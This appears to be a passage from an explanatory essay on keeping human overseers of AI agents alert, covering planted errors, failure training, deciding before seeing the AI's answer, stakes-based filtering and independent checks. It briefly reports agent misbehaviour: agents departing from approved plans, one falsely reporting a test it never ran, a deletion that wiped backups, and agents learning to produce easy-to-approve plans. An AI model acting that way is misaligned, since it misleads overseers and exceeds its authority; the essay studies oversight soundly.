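Buser and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without planted threats, so none of this establishes that the threats make screeners more vigilant. Laboratory searches for rare targets provide better evidence. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that Wolfe and colleagues tested remedies in seven experiments in 2007 and found that one worked, which was to include bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. Forcing people to slow down did not make them more accurate. Peltier and Becker tried showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet inspected, but that did not help either.

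People shown planted failures may mostly learn to find the planted kind. In laboratory searches for rare letters, planting targets and giving feedback reduced misses, but misses fell more for letters that were planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that people had learned to look for those letters' features rather than inspecting more of the display. By analogy, a reviewer who often sees planted typing errors in addresses may get better at checking addresses but no better at noticing that two accounts belong to different people.

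The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is a little more encouraging, because people fixed more silent defects after feedback even though the later defects were different. But all of those defects passed the supplied checks, so people may have learned only to distrust the checks.

Planting errors is now common advice for AI oversight. A consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* recommends it to banks, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends it too. Neither source reports a trial with people who oversee agents. Planting errors in 3% of an agent's work adds only about 3% to the reviewer's load. The firm also has to make sure that no planted error takes effect, as Anthropic did by displaying a dangerous command that could not run.

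Scoring individual reviewers would take longer. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough comparison between people. They needed more once most scores were above 90%. A reviewer who checks 20 patches a day, with errors planted in 3% of them, would take about 167 working days to see 100 planted errors.

### Training with failures and warnings about them

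An employer can also expose people to failures in training, before the real work begins. In a 2008 study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the cause and recommended a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

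In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures in training. When the aid missed another fault a little later, the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the first group had learned from the earlier miss what the others had learned in training.

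So the training helped about as much as experiencing one failure. That is worthwhile if the first failure might destroy a customer's records, but not if it would only misplace an address. The training took almost no extra time, because both groups practised for the same three 20-minute periods. However, each group had only about a dozen students, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

The benefit did not carry over to another kind of error. At the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. By then the aid had missed two faults in the same session. Conversely, in an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missing alarms.

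A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis did so even though they had called up all the information they needed to reject it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated aid when it is wrong. The missed-alarm result is compatible with the review's conclusions if "simple practice" means practice with an aid that works.

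Warnings seem to help when they are specific. Bahner and colleagues told students that the aid might fail, and most of them still missed its first failure. Bagheri and Jamieson told people when the automation was likely to fail, and their monitoring improved. An overseer who is told that an agent "confuses customers who share a name" can check those merges more closely, whereas "AI can make mistakes" gives no reason to check one merge more closely than another. Even detailed information has limits. Gegoff and colleagues found that explanations did not stop people from accepting a reliable computer's rare bad advice, even though participants learned after every mission whether the advice had been right.

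*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of disclosing an AI's limitations. In the study, 418 people in the UK with no expertise rated 15 predictions by an AI that checks photographs for skin cancer. Beforehand, one group saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction. Other groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples. Compared with seeing no examples, learning about the limitations affected ratings of individual predictions in some analyses but not in others. It had no reliable effect on people's general trust in the system.

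Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, as expected, since participants never learned which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they learned beforehand. This conclusion is less secure than it sounds because, for most of their measures, calibration was the distance between a person's rating and the AI's performance on that person's set of cases. Someone who rated everything at 70% would therefore look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another. In the raw trust ratings, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions explained another 5.4%. The experiment also did not test whether anyone would reject a wrong prediction.

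### Deciding before seeing the answer

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied cognitive forcing, which is designing a system so that people have to think before accepting its answer, for example by recording their own decision first. Ventura and colleagues, summarising that research, report that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance and can make people and AI more accurate together. But people like such systems less, which matters to companies that sell them.

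The method suits short judgements with few possible answers. A reviewer can decide in a minute whether two accounts belong to the same person, before seeing the agent's answer. For a software patch, deciding first could mean fixing the bug, which would make the agent unnecessary. A developer could instead write down what a correct fix must achieve, which might expose a misreading of the bug report.

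Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, tried something similar with coding agents' plans. They first interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans with little scrutiny. One had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another thought that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes later on. The team then built a tool that splits a plan into parts so that developers can challenge an assumption or add a test of success. Sixteen developers used this tool and a coding agent's ordinary planning mode. With the new tool, more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and they felt more in control but took longer. The team compared the developers' comments, ratings and review times, so it is unclear whether they would have caught more flaws with the tool.

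Coding agents also frequently depart from the plans they are given, according to an analysis of 16,991 runs cited by Felder and colleagues. An overseer who has approved a good plan therefore still needs to check the result.

### Fewer prompts, kept for higher stakes

If long runs of harmless prompts wear people down, showing fewer of them should help, but only to a limited extent. In Anthropic's test, refusals fell from about 17% to about 5%. Even if earlier prompts caused that whole fall, a filter that passed on every dangerous command and very little else would only roughly triple the detection rate, and people would still approve about five in six dangerous commands.

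The filter will also miss some dangerous commands, and nobody will review those. If it passes a share s of the dangerous commands to reviewers, the overall detection rate is 0.17 × s, or about 15% when s is 90%. If s is below about 29%, the firm would catch more by showing reviewers every command, where the detection rate is 5%.

Filtering may also help by making failures more common among the cases people see, since people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are less rare. If all the bad merges involve customers with the same name, a reviewer who sees only merges of that kind will see one bad merge in 20 instead of one in 2,000. Planting errors also raises the rate, but artificially, while filtering raises it by leaving fewer cases to review.

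Developers already sort actions informally by stakes. Five of the ten practitioners in the WAYPOINT interviews had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the code later. Relying on undo is sensible if it works, but at PocketOS the deletion also removed the backups. Somebody has to test whether a restore works before classing an action as reversible, and the classification should depend on what the agent's credentials allow rather than on how the agent describes its request. The rule also needs the checking threshold, because an error that does little harm may not be worth a prompt even if nobody can reverse it.

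### Proposals without trials

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They also worry, as few others do, that if developers train agents on user approvals, tired users will reward confident, easy-to-skim plans, and later agents will produce more of them. They wrote a position paper and call for tests of their proposals. The table lists some of these proposals, each beside the closest trial described here.

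| Proposal | Closest trial | What the trial measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate people between assisted and unassisted work | The 1996 flight-simulator experiment | Failures caught |
| Plant known errors | Buser and colleagues | Whether scores predict detection of real threats |
| Record a decision before seeing the agent's | Buçinca and colleagues | Reliance on the AI |
| Support review of related changes as a batch | Felder and colleagues, on plans | Comments, ratings and time |
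| Track whether reviewers seek more evidence as stakes rise | None; a new proposal | – |

They also suggest limits on what an agent may do alone, explicit verification before consequential actions, enforced breaks, and reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work. Several of these seem worth adopting without a trial, since breaks take little time and a reviewer with an output target has an obvious reason to skim.

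Monitoring the reviewers needs more caution. A firm could watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, but this also happens when people get better at the job. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who is being timed can leave the window open while doing something else.

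### Checking against a standard the agent did not supply

Some checks do not depend much on anyone's attention. Before a merge, a script can compare the two customers' dates of birth and payment details, using records that existed before the agent started, and block the merge if they differ. It can apply the same test to all 2,000 merges. Because the records don't come from the agent, the script can catch a misreading that the agent repeats every time.

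Running the same agent again won't catch a misreading that every run shares, even if the operator accepts only answers on which several runs agree. A test that the agent writes has the same weakness. A person's second look can fail in the same way. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people searched each display twice. If someone misses 30% of targets by chance, they should miss only 9% on both looks. If something about the target makes it hard to see, they will probably miss it again.

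Mitchell and colleagues propose checking agents' summaries against the raw logs of their actions. This would expose an agent that reports a test it never ran, but not the bad merge, because the note and the log could both record that the agent had merged two accounts. Showing that the accounts belong to different people requires information about the customers.

Outside checks catch only the errors that someone thought of, and the person who writes the rule can make a mistake, for example by treating a married couple with a shared card as one customer. People may also trust a pass more than they should, as seems to have happened with the silent defects in the coding experiment. If the script stops 90% of bad merges and a reviewer catches 39% of the rest, about 6% still get through, when the firm's limit allowed 0.4%. The 39% is probably too high, because the script will have removed the easy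 cases. A firm with a limit that strict also needs a way to undo the merge.

### Making an agent worse to keep people alert

If steady automation makes people inattentive, a less steady agent might be safer. Let p₁ and d₁ be the error rate and detection rate with the steady system, and p₂ and d₂ those with the unsteady one. Fewer errors get through with the unsteady system if

p₂ / p₁ < (1 − d₁) / (1 − d₂)

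With the detection rates from the original flight-simulator experiment, 33% for constant automation and 82% for alternating automation, the right-hand side is 0.67 / 0.18, or 3.7. A firm could therefore let the agent make more than three times as many errors and still benefit, before counting the extra work of finding and fixing them. With Anthropic's figures of 5% and 17%, it is 0.95 / 0.83, or 1.14, so an increase in errors of more than 14% would do net harm. The benefit depends on how many errors people still miss once they are alert, which with agents may be most of them.

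The idea looks worse for rare failures. If the rate of bad merges doubled from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000, a reviewer who handles 100 merges a day would see a bad one every two weeks instead of every four, which seems unlikely to keep anyone alert. Making failures common enough to keep reviewers alert adds far more errors than the extra alertness removes. In the tool searches by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 3 tools per 1,000 pictures when 1% of the pictures contained a tool, 16 when 10% did, and 35 when 50% did.

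Experiments with AI advice support the same conclusion. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent more time when they had the worse AI, but the extra time brought little or no gain in accuracy. In the study by Gegoff and colleagues, participants did better with the more reliable computer.

Planted errors avoid the problem because the reviewer sees more failures but the customer doesn't. Another experiment, *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*, had a similar effect without planted errors. It misled people about how many targets they had missed, and they then found more of the rare ones. An employer who did this would be lying to staff about their work, and the effect would presumably end when they found out.

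A developer could instead randomly vary the order of the agent's steps or the wording of its notes without changing its accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested whether this keeps reviewers alert, and it has a drawback that planted errors don't. An unusual route is sometimes a sign that an agent is in trouble, as Mehta found with Gemini, and random variation would make that sign harder to notice among harmless differences.
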